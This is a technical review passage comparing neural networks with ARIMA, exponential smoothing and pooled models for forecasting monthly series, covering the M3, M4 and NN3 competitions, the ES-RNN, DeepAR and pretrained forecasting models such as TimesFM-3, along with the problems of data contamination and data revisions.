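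The networks had little training data for the number of weights they had to estimate. Each series had 63 to 108 training months, from which ARIMA estimates a handful of parameters and the feed-forward network up to 78. The LSTM had six units and took three past months as inputs, which gives it 199 weights if it processed the months in sequence and 247 if it processed them together.

The theory of linear regression gives a rough estimate of the harm from unnecessary weights. A regression that fits $p$ of them to $n$ examples lowers the squared error on those examples by a share of about $p/n$ and raises it on new ones by about $p/(n-p-1)$. The feed-forward network's fit was 19% better than ARIMA's. With 90 examples, 17 unnecessary weights would produce that improvement and raise the RMSE on new months by about 11%. The network's sMAPE was 17% above ARIMA's, so estimation error of this kind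 could explain most of the gap. For the LSTM, the same calculation gives 26 unnecessary weights and an RMSE about 19% higher, less than a third of the gap that Makridakis and colleagues measured.

Something else must have hurt the LSTM, most likely its settings. Tuning it for every series would have taken too long, so the researchers chose one design based on a sample of series and used it for all 1,045, training for 500 epochs each time. They also replaced the tanh function with a linear one, so nothing limited the forecast after an unusual month. The recurrent network used only linear functions, so its forecast was a weighted sum of the values from three past months, like an autoregression with three lags. Its poor result therefore isn't evidence about nonlinear models.

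The researchers trained 100 feed-forward networks per series and averaged their forecasts, but report a negligible gain. Most of the excess error must therefore have been common to all 100 networks rather than due to their random starting weights.

### Tuning and the length of the series

One fair objection is that these networks were small and barely tuned, and that a specialist would have done better. The NN3 competition, which Crone, Hibon and Nikolopoulos reported in 2011, is the best evidence on this because each contestant built and tuned their own method. It compared 22 neural network and related methods with 11 statistical ones on a subset of the monthly M3 series, with forecasts up to 18 months ahead.

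| Method in NN3 | sMAPE (%) | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 14.89 | 1.13 |
| Best network (Illies) | 15.18 | 1.25 |
| ForecastPro (commercial software) | 15.44 | 1.17 |
| Damped exponential smoothing | 15.90 | 1.17 |
| Second-best network (Flores) | 16.31 | 1.20 |
| Network from the original M3 contest | 16.81 | 1.21 |

No network beat Theta, and only one, an echo state network, beat damped exponential smoothing on sMAPE. The echo state network came third on sMAPE and eleventh on MASE. Its recurrent weights stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output layer. Expert tuning did narrow the gap to the simple methods, since four entries improved on the network from M3. That network had scored 14.1% over all 3,003 series in 2000, almost the same as the Box-Jenkins entry.

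Longer series should help more, since estimation error falls as the data grow. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that their result may be due to the short M3 series. In Cracan's retail sales tests, the LSTM's average error was higher than ARIMA's by 1.1 percentage points with 84 months of training data, 0.6 with about 100 months, and 0.1 with about 50 years, though the test years also differed. Cracan chose the LSTM's settings by how well they forecast the last 12 months, which were the test months. This favored the LSTM, but it still did not beat ARIMA on average in any of the three periods.

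Few economic series have 50 years of comparable history. The other way to get more examples is to train one network on many series, as Makridakis and co-authors did when they returned to the M3 data in 2023.

### A network for ARIMA's errors

If ARIMA captures linear patterns well and a network can capture nonlinear ones, a forecaster might use both. G. Peter Zhang, the co-author of the retail sales study above, proposed the best-known way of doing this in 2003. It treats a series as the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part:

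$$y_t = L_t + N_t$$

The forecaster first fits an ARIMA model, which gives an estimate $\hat L_t$, and records its errors, $r_t = y_t - \hat L_t$. A feed-forward network then learns to predict the next error from the last $q$ errors, and the final forecast is the sum of the two:

$$\hat y_t = \hat L_t + f(r_{t-1}, \dots, r_{t-q})$$

Suppose ARIMA forecasts a price of 113, and the network predicts from ARIMA's recent errors that this forecast will be 1.5 too low. The hybrid forecast is then 114.5.

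Zhang tested the method on annual sunspot numbers, annual counts of lynx trapped in Canada, and the weekly exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. The hybrid had lower errors than either model alone. None of these series was monthly, and only the exchange rate was economic. The sunspot and lynx series have lopsided cycles that linear models handle badly, but most monthly economic series have no such regular cycle.

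The method works only if the errors contain a pattern that the network can learn. If they are pure noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the network's corrections have a standard deviation of 1.5, the RMSE rises from 5 to 5.22. In financial series, the main pattern left in the errors is often their changing variance, which doesn't help the network predict the errors themselves. The formula also assumes that the two parts add together, but they might multiply.

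Taskaya-Temizel and Casey tested the hybrid on their nine series, five of them retail sales series with 120 months and four industrial production series with 384 to 660 months. They used an autoregression for the linear part and forecast the last 12 months one month at a time. The hybrid beat the autoregression on six series, but four of those gains were below 3%. Its RMSE was 32% higher than the autoregression's on total retail sales and 2.5% higher on average over the nine series. The researchers counted five series on which one of the two single models beat the hybrid, two of them by small margins.

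Their tables also show that a weak benchmark or a lucky run can decide such a comparison. For total industrial production, Zhang and Qi had earlier reported an RMSE of 8.94 for ARIMA and 1.62 for their best network on the same data, an apparent reduction of 82%. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's autoregression, with its order chosen by the AICc, had an RMSE of 0.85. They trained each network from 30 random starts, and the networks beat the autoregression on two of the nine series when judged by the average run and on eight when judged by the best run.

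Cracan's version of the hybrid, which used an LSTM to model ARIMA's errors, was no more accurate on average than ARIMA alone. Its average error over the three retail sales periods was 2.00%, against 1.94% for ARIMA.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use larger networks and more systematic tuning. In *Shock Propagation in LSTM Multivariate Time Series Systems*, written for the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), Chan-Lau and Quach (2025) compared LSTMs with vector autoregressions on US data. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts each variable with a linear regression on the past values of all the variables. Their LSTM also learned from six variables at once, but because all six describe the same economy, it had no more months to learn from than a network trained on a single series.

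The researchers trained and tuned the models on data up to 2015, trying 100 settings for each LSTM, and forecast one step ahead over the following years. They converted most variables to growth over the previous 12 months and measured errors in standard deviations. On quarterly data, the LSTM was more accurate than the VAR on all six variables. Its RMSE for unemployment over the whole test was 1.59, against 4.01 for the VAR. On monthly data, the VAR was more accurate on four of the six, and the LSTM was slightly better on industrial production (0.600 against 0.608) and the dollar index (0.358 against 0.371).

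Most of the quarterly gap comes from 2020 onward, when the pandemic pushed the data far outside their earlier range. A VAR's forecast moves in proportion to its inputs, so an extreme quarter produces an extreme forecast for the next one. An LSTM's output is bounded, which probably limited its errors. This would be an advantage in a volatile series even if the network couldn't foresee shocks.

The VAR was also a weak benchmark. With eight lags of six variables, each quarterly equation has 49 coefficients to estimate from about 115 quarters. By the regression rule above, estimation error raises its squared error by about 75%. The monthly equations have 85 coefficients but about 350 months of data, so the increase is only about 32%. That difference could help explain why the VAR did so much better on monthly data. The monthly LSTM had almost 15,000 weights, so its respectable results must have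 come from the limits on its training rather than from a small size.

The study has no ARIMA or naive benchmark, which matters most for the dollar index. Eleven of the 12 monthly changes that make up next month's annual growth rate are already known. If the index is a random walk with steady volatility, forecasting no change in the index next month gives an RMSE of about $1/\sqrt{12} = 0.29$ standard deviations of the annual growth rate. Both models had larger errors than that over the full test, though the comparison is approximate because volatility changed during those years.

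Other recent work uses daily data, which provide many more training examples. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Platinum and palladium price forecasting through neural networks*, trained networks on about 50 years of daily prices and compared 120 settings for the two metals. The settings differed partly in the share of data reserved for testing, so a setting can look good because its test period was easier. Sitaula and Opitz's networks, also trained on daily data, did not beat the naive forecast on average.

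## Networks trained on many related series, including product demand

A pooled network is a single network trained on many series. It forecasts each series from that series' own past, as a single-series network does, but it uses the same weights for every series and learns them from all the training examples. Pooling therefore reduces estimation error, which probably caused much of the gap between single-series networks and ARIMA. Forecast accuracy is still limited by the information in each series' own past. If a stock index's past contains no information about its next change, training on a thousand other series won't make that change predictable.

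### Why pooling makes a flexible model affordable

By the regression rule from the previous section, fitting three weights to the 108 examples in a 120-month series raises the squared error on new months by about 3%. Least squares cannot fit 1,000 weights to so few examples. But 1,000 such series provide 108,000 examples, and fitting one model with 1,000 weights to all of them raises the error by only 0.9%. The true increase is somewhat higher for economic series, because they share shocks and their examples partly repeat one another.

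However, one set of weights has to fit series that behave differently. Suppose that in half the series 30% of each monthly change carries over to the next month, and in the other half 10% of it reverses. A pooled regression on only the last change gives it a weight of 0.1, which raises the squared error by about 4% in both groups. Separate regressions would raise it by about 1%. The pooled regression does worse because one past change isn't enough to tell which group a series belongs to. A nonlinear model that takes the last 24 changes as inputs can partly tell the groups apart.

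Pooling also gives a network more examples of rare events. A series whose sales jump from 2,000 to 2,200 boxes may have had only one or two such jumps before. If half of all jumps vanish the next month and half are permanent, a forecast of 2,100 has an RMSE of 100, compared with 141 for the naive forecast of 2,200. A network can estimate the proportion that vanish from thousands of jumps in other series, although it still cannot tell whether the latest jump will last.

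### Why the series need not be alike

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that pooling does not require the series to resemble one another. Applying an automatic ARIMA procedure to 1,000 series, for example, gives 1,000 pairs of a history and a forecast. A single function can reproduce every pair, because a function can assign any output to each distinct input and the ARIMA procedure gives identical histories the same forecast.

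The proof assumes that the function takes the whole history. If a pooled model uses only the last 12 months, two series can be identical over those months but different before them, and separate ARIMA models could then forecast them differently. Pooled models therefore need a longer memory than separate ones. The proof also shows only that a suitable function exists. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that training may not find it.

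A second result limits how far the error on new data can exceed the error on training data. Take $K$ independent series with $N$ effective observations each, and scale the errors to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap for a pooled model is below

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{J}| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

where $|\mathcal{J}|$ is the number of functions that the training procedure can choose from. For separate models, the product of the numbers of choices for each series replaces $|\mathcal{J}|$. Software that picks one of three models for each of 1,000 series is choosing among $3^{1000}$ combinations. The complexity of separate models thus grows with the number of series, while that of a pooled model stays the same. For autoregressions, the guarantees are equal when the pooled model has as many lags as all the separate models combined.

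This is a worst-case limit on the average error over all the series, and a better limit does not guarantee better forecasts. For one series alone, the limit favours the separate model.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested the idea on 617 monthly series from the first Makridakis competition. One linear autoregression with 25 lags, fitted by least squares to all the series, had a lower average MASE than automatic ARIMA, ETS and Theta, each fitted separately to every series. The ARIMA models used about 1,600 parameters in total. Increasing the pooled model's lags from 12 to 13 improved its accuracy by almost 30%. With 13 lags, a model can calculate last year's change from November to December, which a seasonal ARIMA model includes by design.

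They also divided the 48,000 monthly series of the M4 competition at random into ten groups and fitted one autoregression to each group. These ten models were more accurate than a single pooled one and than the separate statistical models. The series in a random group are no more alike than those in the whole collection, so the gain must have come from the ten models having more weights in total than the pooled one.

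Pooled linear models have done worse elsewhere. The table shows average absolute errors from the *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), a public collection of datasets and benchmark results.

| Monthly dataset | ARIMA | ETS | Pooled regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 655 | 626 | 693 |
| M4 | 575 | 583 | 596 |
| Tourism | 2,537 | 2,005 | 2,187 |
| Hospital products | 19.6 | 18.0 | 19.2 |

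Pooled regression beat ARIMA on two of the four datasets and ETS on none. Unlike MASE, these averages give the most influence to the largest series, and this may explain part of the conflict. But on the monthly M3 series, Montero-Manso and Hyndman also found that a pooled linear model never came close to the separate statistical methods, while a pooled network with five layers of 32 units almost matched them. On 107 monthly US macroeconomic indicators, already differenced and in logs where appropriate, the linear model beat only two of the three separate methods.

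### How the ES-RNN combines separate and shared parts

Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) observe in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that networks trained across many series tend to average their responses too much. The ES-RNN, developed by Smyl, addresses this by giving each series its own exponential smoothing equations and sharing one recurrent network among them all. Smyl (2020) describes the model in detail in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*.

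For a monthly series the equations track a level $l_t$ and a seasonal factor $s_t$ for each calendar month:

$$l_t = \alpha\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+12} = \beta\frac{y_t}{l_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t$$

These are the Holt-Winters equations without the trend, which the network supplies instead. Each series has its own 14 parameters: the smoothing coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and 12 starting seasonal factors.

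Suppose a toy maker's level was 2,000 boxes in November, its December factor is 3, and it sells 6,300 boxes in December. Dividing these sales by the factor gives 2,100. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the new level is $0.3 \times 2{,}100 + 0.7 \times 2{,}000 = 2{,}030$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor for next December rises to 3.02.

The model then prepares a window covering at least the last 12 months. It divides each value by the latest level and by the seasonal factor for its month, and takes the logarithm. December's input is $\log(6{,}300/(2{,}030 \times 3)) = 0.034$. As with window normalization, this gives the network inputs of similar size from large and small series. The logarithm also limits the influence of outliers. Six more inputs indicate the type of series, such as finance or macroeconomics.

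The shared network for monthly data has four LSTM layers, each with a memory of 50 numbers. The layers take their previous state from 1, 3, 6 and 12 months earlier, which helps them carry information over long periods. A final linear layer produces 18 outputs, one for each month ahead. To turn an output into a forecast, the model reverses the preparation:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \exp(\text{output}_h) \times l_t \times s_{t+h}$$

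If the first output is 0.02 and January's factor is 0.8, the toy maker's January forecast is $1.020 \times 2{,}030 \times 0.8 = 1{,}657$ boxes.

Training adjusts the 14 numbers for each series and the shared weights together, so the seasonal adjustment changes to improve the forecasts. Smyl considers this crucial. When he had earlier removed seasonality with STL before training a network, he could not beat classical methods on the monthly M3 series. With a 12-month window, the shared network has roughly 75,000 weights, fewer than two for each of the 48,000 series.

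Because Smyl's model learns in logs, its forecasts came out too high on average, so he penalized forecasts above the outcome slightly more than those below it. He added another penalty to keep the level smooth, because otherwise the network fitted false seasonal patterns. He thinks he might not have won without this second penalty. For the final forecasts, he split the series at random into two halves, trained a network on each, repeated this six to nine times, and averaged the results, including those from the last few epochs of each run.

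### The M4 competition

The M4 competition of 2018 covered 100,000 series, 48,000 of them monthly. The monthly series include 10,987 from finance and 10,016 from macroeconomics, according to *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022). Entrants forecast 18 months ahead using only the past values and the type of series. The organizers ranked methods by the overall weighted average (OWA), which is the average of a method's sMAPE and MASE, each divided by Naive 2's score on the same measure.

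*Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) gives the scores on the monthly series. The benchmark is the Comb average of exponential smoothing methods.

| Method | sMAPE (%) | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, 40 networks | 12.05 | 0.829 |
| ES-RNN | 12.13 | 0.836 |
| Comb | 13.43 | 0.920 |
| Naive 2 | 14.43 | 1.000 |

The ES-RNN's sMAPE was 9.7% below Comb's and 16% below Naive 2's. *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model* (2020) reports that the ES-RNN beat all 60 other submissions on each of the three measures on monthly data. Ebrahim and El-Kotory found in 2026 that it still beat every pretrained model on a sample of these series.

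*ARIMA_PLUS* (2025) tested the ARIMA-based forecasting system in Google's BigQuery database on the same 48,000 series. The system's sMAPE was 13.59%, so the ES-RNN's was about 11% lower. This is a large gain for a single type of model over a modern automatic ARIMA system, and it comes from series with trends and seasons as well as from series close to random walks. On the daily M4 series, the ES-RNN did worse than Naive 2, with an OWA of 1.046.

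Entries that used only machine learning did badly. *N-BEATS* (2019) reports that there were six, and Smyl and colleagues report that pure machine learning and neural network methods were less accurate than ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and trailed combinations of those methods by more. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*. The runner-up also pooled the data, but used machine learning only to choose the weights for averaging statistical forecasts.

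A later pure method, N-BEATS, did better. It is a pooled network built from stacks of ordinary fully connected layers, with no exponential smoothing. The 40-network version in the table had an sMAPE 0.6% lower than the ES-RNN's, but this lead means little because N-BEATS came after the contest, when the test months were public. The result does show that a network can reach this accuracy without built-in statistical equations.

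### Recurrent networks without a contest expert

Smyl tuned the ES-RNN for the M4 competition. Hewamalage and colleagues asked whether standard recurrent networks with largely automatic tuning could replace ETS and ARIMA in everyday use. They left out the M4 winners because those methods were hard to apply to new data. Their networks were competitive in many situations but, in their words, "no silver bullets".

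Networks learned seasonality from unadjusted data when all the series had similar seasonal patterns. When the patterns differed, as in mixed collections such as M4, the researchers recommend removing seasonality first. Differences between datasets may also explain some of the earlier disagreement about whether single-series networks need seasonal adjustment.

The 2016 CIF competition had only 72 monthly series, 24 of them real banking data and 48 artificial. Smyl won with two pooled LSTM networks, one for the series that needed 12-month forecasts and one for those that needed six-month forecasts. A few dozen series were therefore enough for a pooled network to win, at least with expert tuning.

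Hewamalage and colleagues simulated series from known formulas. They created the same amount of data as one long series or as many short ones, and mixed series from different formulas to vary how alike they were. Pooled recurrent networks and pooled decision trees were competitive when series were short, when the collection was mixed, and when the forecaster knew little about the patterns. Linear models were at a disadvantage when the formulas were nonlinear. Forecasters of real series rarely know which of these cases applies.

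### Ensembles of deep networks on the M3 data

In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (online 2022, print 2023), Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues returned to the 1,045 monthly M3 series on which single-series networks had lost to ARIMA. They trained four types of pooled network: a feed-forward network; the LSTM-based DeepAR; a transformer, which weights past months by their relevance to the forecast; and WaveNet, which applies sliding filters to past values. They trained 50 networks of each type from different random starts and took the median of the 200 forecasts. The statistical benchmark was the median of the ARIMA and ETS forecasts.

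| sMAPE (%) | Month 1 | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.02 | 9.55 | 11.03 | 15.36 | 11.98 |
| ETS | 8.24 | 9.09 | 10.68 | 13.72 | 11.17 |
| ARIMA and ETS | 7.91 | 8.93 | 10.31 | 13.66 | 10.97 |
| DeepAR, 50 networks | 8.05 | 9.23 | 10.91 | 13.60 | 11.25 |
| All 200 networks | 8.55 | 8.83 | 9.90 | 12.50 | 10.41 |

The 200 networks beat the statistical pair by 5.1% overall. They were 8.1% worse at one month ahead and 8.5% better over months 13 to 18. None of the four network types alone beat ETS on sMAPE. On MASE, the networks' lead over the statistical pair was 2.3%. Their lead over ARIMA is 13%, or 8% using ARIMA's lower sMAPE of 11.28% from the 2018 study of the same series. They are 4.4% ahead of Theta's 2018 score of 10.89%.

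Makridakis and colleagues suggest that the pattern across horizons comes from how the methods are fitted. ARIMA and ETS minimize the error one month ahead, while these networks minimize the error over all 18 months together. When the researchers fitted Holt's exponential smoothing both ways, the 18-month version was worse at short horizons and better at long ones. Some of the networks' advantage at long horizons may therefore come from the training objective, which a statistical method could also use.

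They also tested all 1,428 monthly M3 series. The 200 networks had an sMAPE of 13.07%, compared with 14.90% for ARIMA, 13.83% for the statistical pair and 13.11% for N-BEATS. The best statistical method in their comparison, from an earlier M3 study, scored 13.43%, so the networks led it by 2.7%. The networks' lead over the statistical pair was smaller on monthly series (5.5%) than on yearly (7.3%) or quarterly series (7.5%), although the researchers' summary emphasizes the monthly gains. When they added an earlier test period, the networks still led by 6.7% on the monthly series. A pooled linear regression with 18 lags scored 17.57%, worse than Naive 2 at 16.89%.

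Training the networks and forecasting the 1,045 series took 20,680 minutes, or about two weeks, compared with 78 minutes for the statistical pair. Tuning took another 7,289 hours, or about 300 days of computing time. About 75 networks gave nearly the same accuracy as 200, which would cut the training time by almost two thirds. A firm that forecasts a thousand products each month could also train less often, since a trained network can forecast from new data without retraining.

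### Monthly product demand

Product demand suits pooling better than stock indices or exchange rates do. A retailer has thousands of related items, many with only two or three years of sales, and it already knows next month's prices and promotions. An ARIMA model fitted to one item, with a promotion variable, has to estimate the effect of promotions from the few in that item's history. A pooled network can estimate it from the promotions of every item, and can forecast a new product's sales from the early sales of similar ones.

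Pooling helps less when each item already has a regular pattern. The hospital dataset in the Monash archive contains monthly patient counts for 767 products related to medical problems, each averaging at least 10 and with no zeros. ETS had an average absolute error of 18.0, compared with 19.2 for pooled linear regression and 19.6 for the older automatic ARIMA. *ARIMA_PLUS*, a more elaborate ARIMA system, scored 18.6 in 2025, with a MASE of 0.79.

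Short histories can also cause problems for a pooled network. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) trained one N-BEATS network on the monthly M4 series, with windows that needed at least 49 training months. Only three M4 series were too short. A network with the same settings could not forecast any product launched within the last four years, so a retailer would have to use a shorter window and provide information such as the product category in place of the missing months.

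Recorded sales can also understate demand, because an item that is out of stock sells nothing, however many customers want it. If a model treats those zeros as demand, it forecasts too little, the firm orders too little, and the item runs out again. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) warn of this cycle in *DeepAR*. They treat such months as missing values and, during training, replace them with values drawn from the model's own forecast.

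### DeepAR and the car-parts data

Salinas and colleagues developed DeepAR at Amazon, where a few items sell in huge quantities and most sell very little. DeepAR is a single LSTM trained on all the items together, and it forecasts a probability distribution for each item. Each month, its inputs are the previous month's sales, the item's age, the calendar month and one or more learned numbers that represent the item or its category. It can also use prices and promotions if the retailer knows them in advance.

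The model divides an item's sales by a scale factor, 1 plus the item's average sales, before they enter the network. An item that sells 4 units a month on average has a factor of 5, so sales of 10 become an input of 2. The model then multiplies the forecast by the same factor. Training also samples high-selling items more often, in proportion to their scale factor, because there are so few of them that they would otherwise rarely appear in training.

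For counts, DeepAR uses the negative binomial distribution, in which sales with mean $\mu$ have variance

$$\text{Var} = \mu + \alpha\mu^2$$

The network outputs $\mu$ and $\alpha$ for each month. With $\mu = 2$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, the variance is 8 and the probability of selling nothing is 40%. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give a 24% probability of negative sales.

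To forecast several months ahead, the model draws a random value from next month's distribution, uses it as the input for the following month, and continues to the end of the horizon. Repeating this 200 times gives 200 possible futures, from which the forecaster can estimate the median or any other percentile for a single month or for the total over several. Because the inputs are sampled values instead of averages, the method avoids the bias that iterated nonlinear forecasts can have.

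The monthly test used 1,046 car parts from a US automobile company, with 42 months for training and eight for testing. The LSTM had three layers of 40 units, or about 33,000 weights. The parts together provided 43,932 months of training data, or about 1.3 months per weight, which is nearly the same ratio as for a much smaller four-unit LSTM trained on a single 120-month series.

Salinas and colleagues scored the forecasts with quantile losses. For the median, the loss is the total absolute error divided by total sales. For the 90th percentile, the loss weights a unit of unmet demand nine times as heavily as a unit of excess stock. The table shows each method's loss relative to that of Snyder and co-authors' negative binomial model, which uses no neural network. The first two columns average over the eight single months, and the last averages over all the spans they tested.

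| Method | Median | 90th percentile | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| LSTM, negative binomial, no scaling | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Snyder's count model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM, bell curve | 1.56 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| ETS | 1.38 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| Croston's method | 1.83 | – | 1.97 |

DeepAR's overall loss was 24% lower than ETS's. Most of this gain probably came from the choice of distribution rather than the network, since Snyder's model beat ETS by 19%, while an LSTM that assumed a normal distribution beat it by only 3%. DeepAR was 6% better than Snyder's model overall but no better at forecasting the median for single months. The comparison doesn't include ARIMA and covers only one eight-month test period.

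### When most months are zero

In the car-parts test, the ranking of the methods and the size of the gaps between them depended on the error measure, because each measure is lowest for a different forecast when many months have zero demand.

A part might sell nothing in 70% of months and 10 units in the other 30%, at random. Its monthly sales then have a median of 0, a mean of 3 and a 90th percentile of 10. No model can predict which months will have sales, so the only choice is which constant to forecast.

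| Forecast every month | Average absolute error | RMSE | 90th-percentile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **3.0** | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4.2 | **4.6** | 2.1 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.4 | **0.7** |

Each forecast scores better on one measure. The naive forecast has an average absolute error of 4.2 on this series, so forecasting zero every month gives a MASE of 0.71. That looks like a good result, but a company that relied on this forecast would hold no stock. With sMAPE, any positive forecast scores the maximum of 200% in a month without sales, and a forecast of zero has no defined score because the formula divides zero by zero.

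For such products, a network trained on absolute error therefore has an advantage over ARIMA when forecasts are scored by MASE and a disadvantage when they are scored by RMSE. A firm deciding how much stock to hold usually needs to forecast an upper percentile of total demand over the delivery time, and neither MASE nor RMSE directly measures the accuracy of that forecast.

Zeros also limit which pooled models a forecaster can use. The ES-RNN multiplies by seasonal factors and takes logarithms, so it assumes positive values and would need changes to forecast the car parts. Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that on a larger set of 2,674 car parts, pooled autoregressions with very few lags beat the separate statistical methods by a wide margin. Adding lags did not improve the pooled models, though it helped on most other datasets. They report the same result for a retailer's weekly profits on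 individual products, which also include many zeros, and have no good explanation for it.

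## Pretrained models applied without training

A pooled network learns from a collection that includes the series it will forecast. A pretrained model, also called a time-series foundation model, learns from a very large collection, and forecasters then apply it to series outside that collection without changing its weights. They do not have to choose model orders or set aside validation months. The approach should help most with short series, because the history serves only as input and does not have to be long enough to estimate weights.

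### From a history to a forecast

Google released TimesFM-3, a pretrained model with about 330 million weights, on 31 August 2026. According to Ebrahim and El-Kotory, the model first normalises the history by subtracting its average and dividing by the standard deviation. If an index averaged 1,500 over the past 240 months with a standard deviation of 300, the latest value of 2,000 becomes 1.67. If every value were ten times as high, the inputs would be the same, so a price level far outside the training data does no harm. TimesFM-3 also removes a straight-line trend from strongly trending series.

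The model then cuts the history into patches of 32 months. The 240 months fill seven and a half patches, and the model pads the incomplete one with zeros that it ignores. A learned transformation turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. These lists pass through 20 transformer layers, which update each patch with a weighted average of itself and the patches before it. The model calculates a relevance score $s_j$ for each patch and converts the scores into shares:

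$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. The scores depend on the data, so a network with fixed weights can still respond differently to each new series. For example, it can give a large share to an earlier patch that resembles the latest months.

The model forecasts all months of the horizon at once, with nine quantiles for each month, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for next month are 1.33, 1.68 and 2.03, reversing the normalisation gives 1,899, 2,004 and 2,109. The median, 2,004, is the point forecast, so MASE suits it better than RMSE does.

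Patches of 32 values fit monthly data awkwardly. A 24-month history fills only part of one patch, which leaves no earlier patch to average over. Because 32 is not a multiple of 12, January falls in a different position in successive patches, which may make seasonal patterns harder to use.

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, avoid patches by using a linear recurrent network that reads one month at a time:

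$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t)\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the month's data and $H_t$ is the memory. The new memory is a linear function of the old one, but $A$ and $B$ change with the data, much as the gates of an LSTM do. The researchers argue that patches discard month-to-month detail such as the timing of a turning point, though this need not happen, because a list of 1,280 numbers has ample room for 32 values. MACROCAST's clearer advantage is that it has only one million weights, few enough to retrain every month.

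### Test data in the training collection

Holding back the last months of a series does not ensure a fair test if the model has already been trained on them. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) identified 401 datasets behind 22 published models, and only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. For example, Chronos and TimesFM were tested on Australian electricity data that had been used to train Lag-Llama and Timer. Overlaps are hard to find because data repositories rename, rescale and resample the same records.

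Removing every duplicate would still leave indirect leakage. A model trained on Germany's DAX index through the crash of early 2020 has learned the shape of that crash. If a researcher tests it on the S&P 500 over the same months, the model may reproduce that shape without any skill at forecasting crashes. One stock index, exchange rate or commodity price can leak information about many others in this way.

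Estimates of the effect of leakage between training and test data vary widely. Meyer and colleagues cite cases in which it improved scores by more than 50%. They also trained a small transformer with and without correlated series from the test period, and the error changed by about 12% on average, according to *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026).

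Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect with daily rainfall. They confirmed value by value that 299 stretches of rain-gauge data were in the training files of Chronos, a family of pretrained models from Amazon. They then compared Chronos's loss on these stretches with its loss on 300 stretches from nearby gauges outside the files. The gauges in the files were harder to forecast. After adjusting for that difference, they put the largest plausible advantage from having been in the training data at 5.2% of the model's loss, or 5.7% if they treated neighbouring gauges as one unit. These percentages refer to the loss Chronos minimises in training, so they do not translate directly into MASE or RMSE.

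They also planted copies of series in training data and counted how many repetitions it took before a model forecast them measurably better. Most models needed between 8 and 80, but Moirai showed no effect even after 320. Chronos's original training probably used each day of the rainfall records only about once. A well-known monthly series such as US industrial production could have been repeated more often, since it may appear in several collections, so the rainfall result is weak evidence about economic data.

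The safest test of a pretrained model uses months after its training data end. Even then, researchers should compare models over the same months instead of comparing one model's accuracy before and after its release. Rainfall after June 2024 was easier for Chronos to forecast than rainfall in 2010–14, and the gap was about twice the effect that Yang and colleagues tried to measure.

### Revised data

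Macroeconomic series add a second problem, which Carriero and colleagues call revision bias. A model trained on today's data file learns from revised figures, even if the file contains none of the test months. Revisions to US GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate.

Researchers can keep later data revisions out of a forecast test by using vintages, which are copies of the data as they stood on a given date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archives monthly vintages of FRED-MD, a database of more than 120 US series. For a forecast made in March 2005, a researcher can use the file published that month. A strict test of a large pretrained model would also need a separately trained model for every month, which would take a lot of compute.

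### TimesFM-3 on series with known formulas

Ebrahim and El-Kotory avoided contamination by generating new series from nine formulas. They made 200 series for each combination of formula and history length (24, 48, 96 or 200 months), 7,200 in total, and forecast the next 12 months of each. TimesFM-3 cannot have memorised these series, although its training collection includes artificial series that may resemble them. The researchers fixed the formulas, methods and tests before making any forecast.

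The classical methods received information about which series had a 12-month season, but TimesFM-3 received only the values. The table shows TimesFM-3's average MASE divided by automatic ARIMA's, so a value below 1 means TimesFM-3 had the lower average error.

| Formula | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 200 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
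| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 0.58 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 0.73 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Break in level | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Growth that levels off | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Intermittent demand | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AR(1) with GARCH errors | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With 200 series, differences below about 6% are usually too small to detect. TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than ARIMA in 11 of the 36 cases and significantly less accurate in 9.

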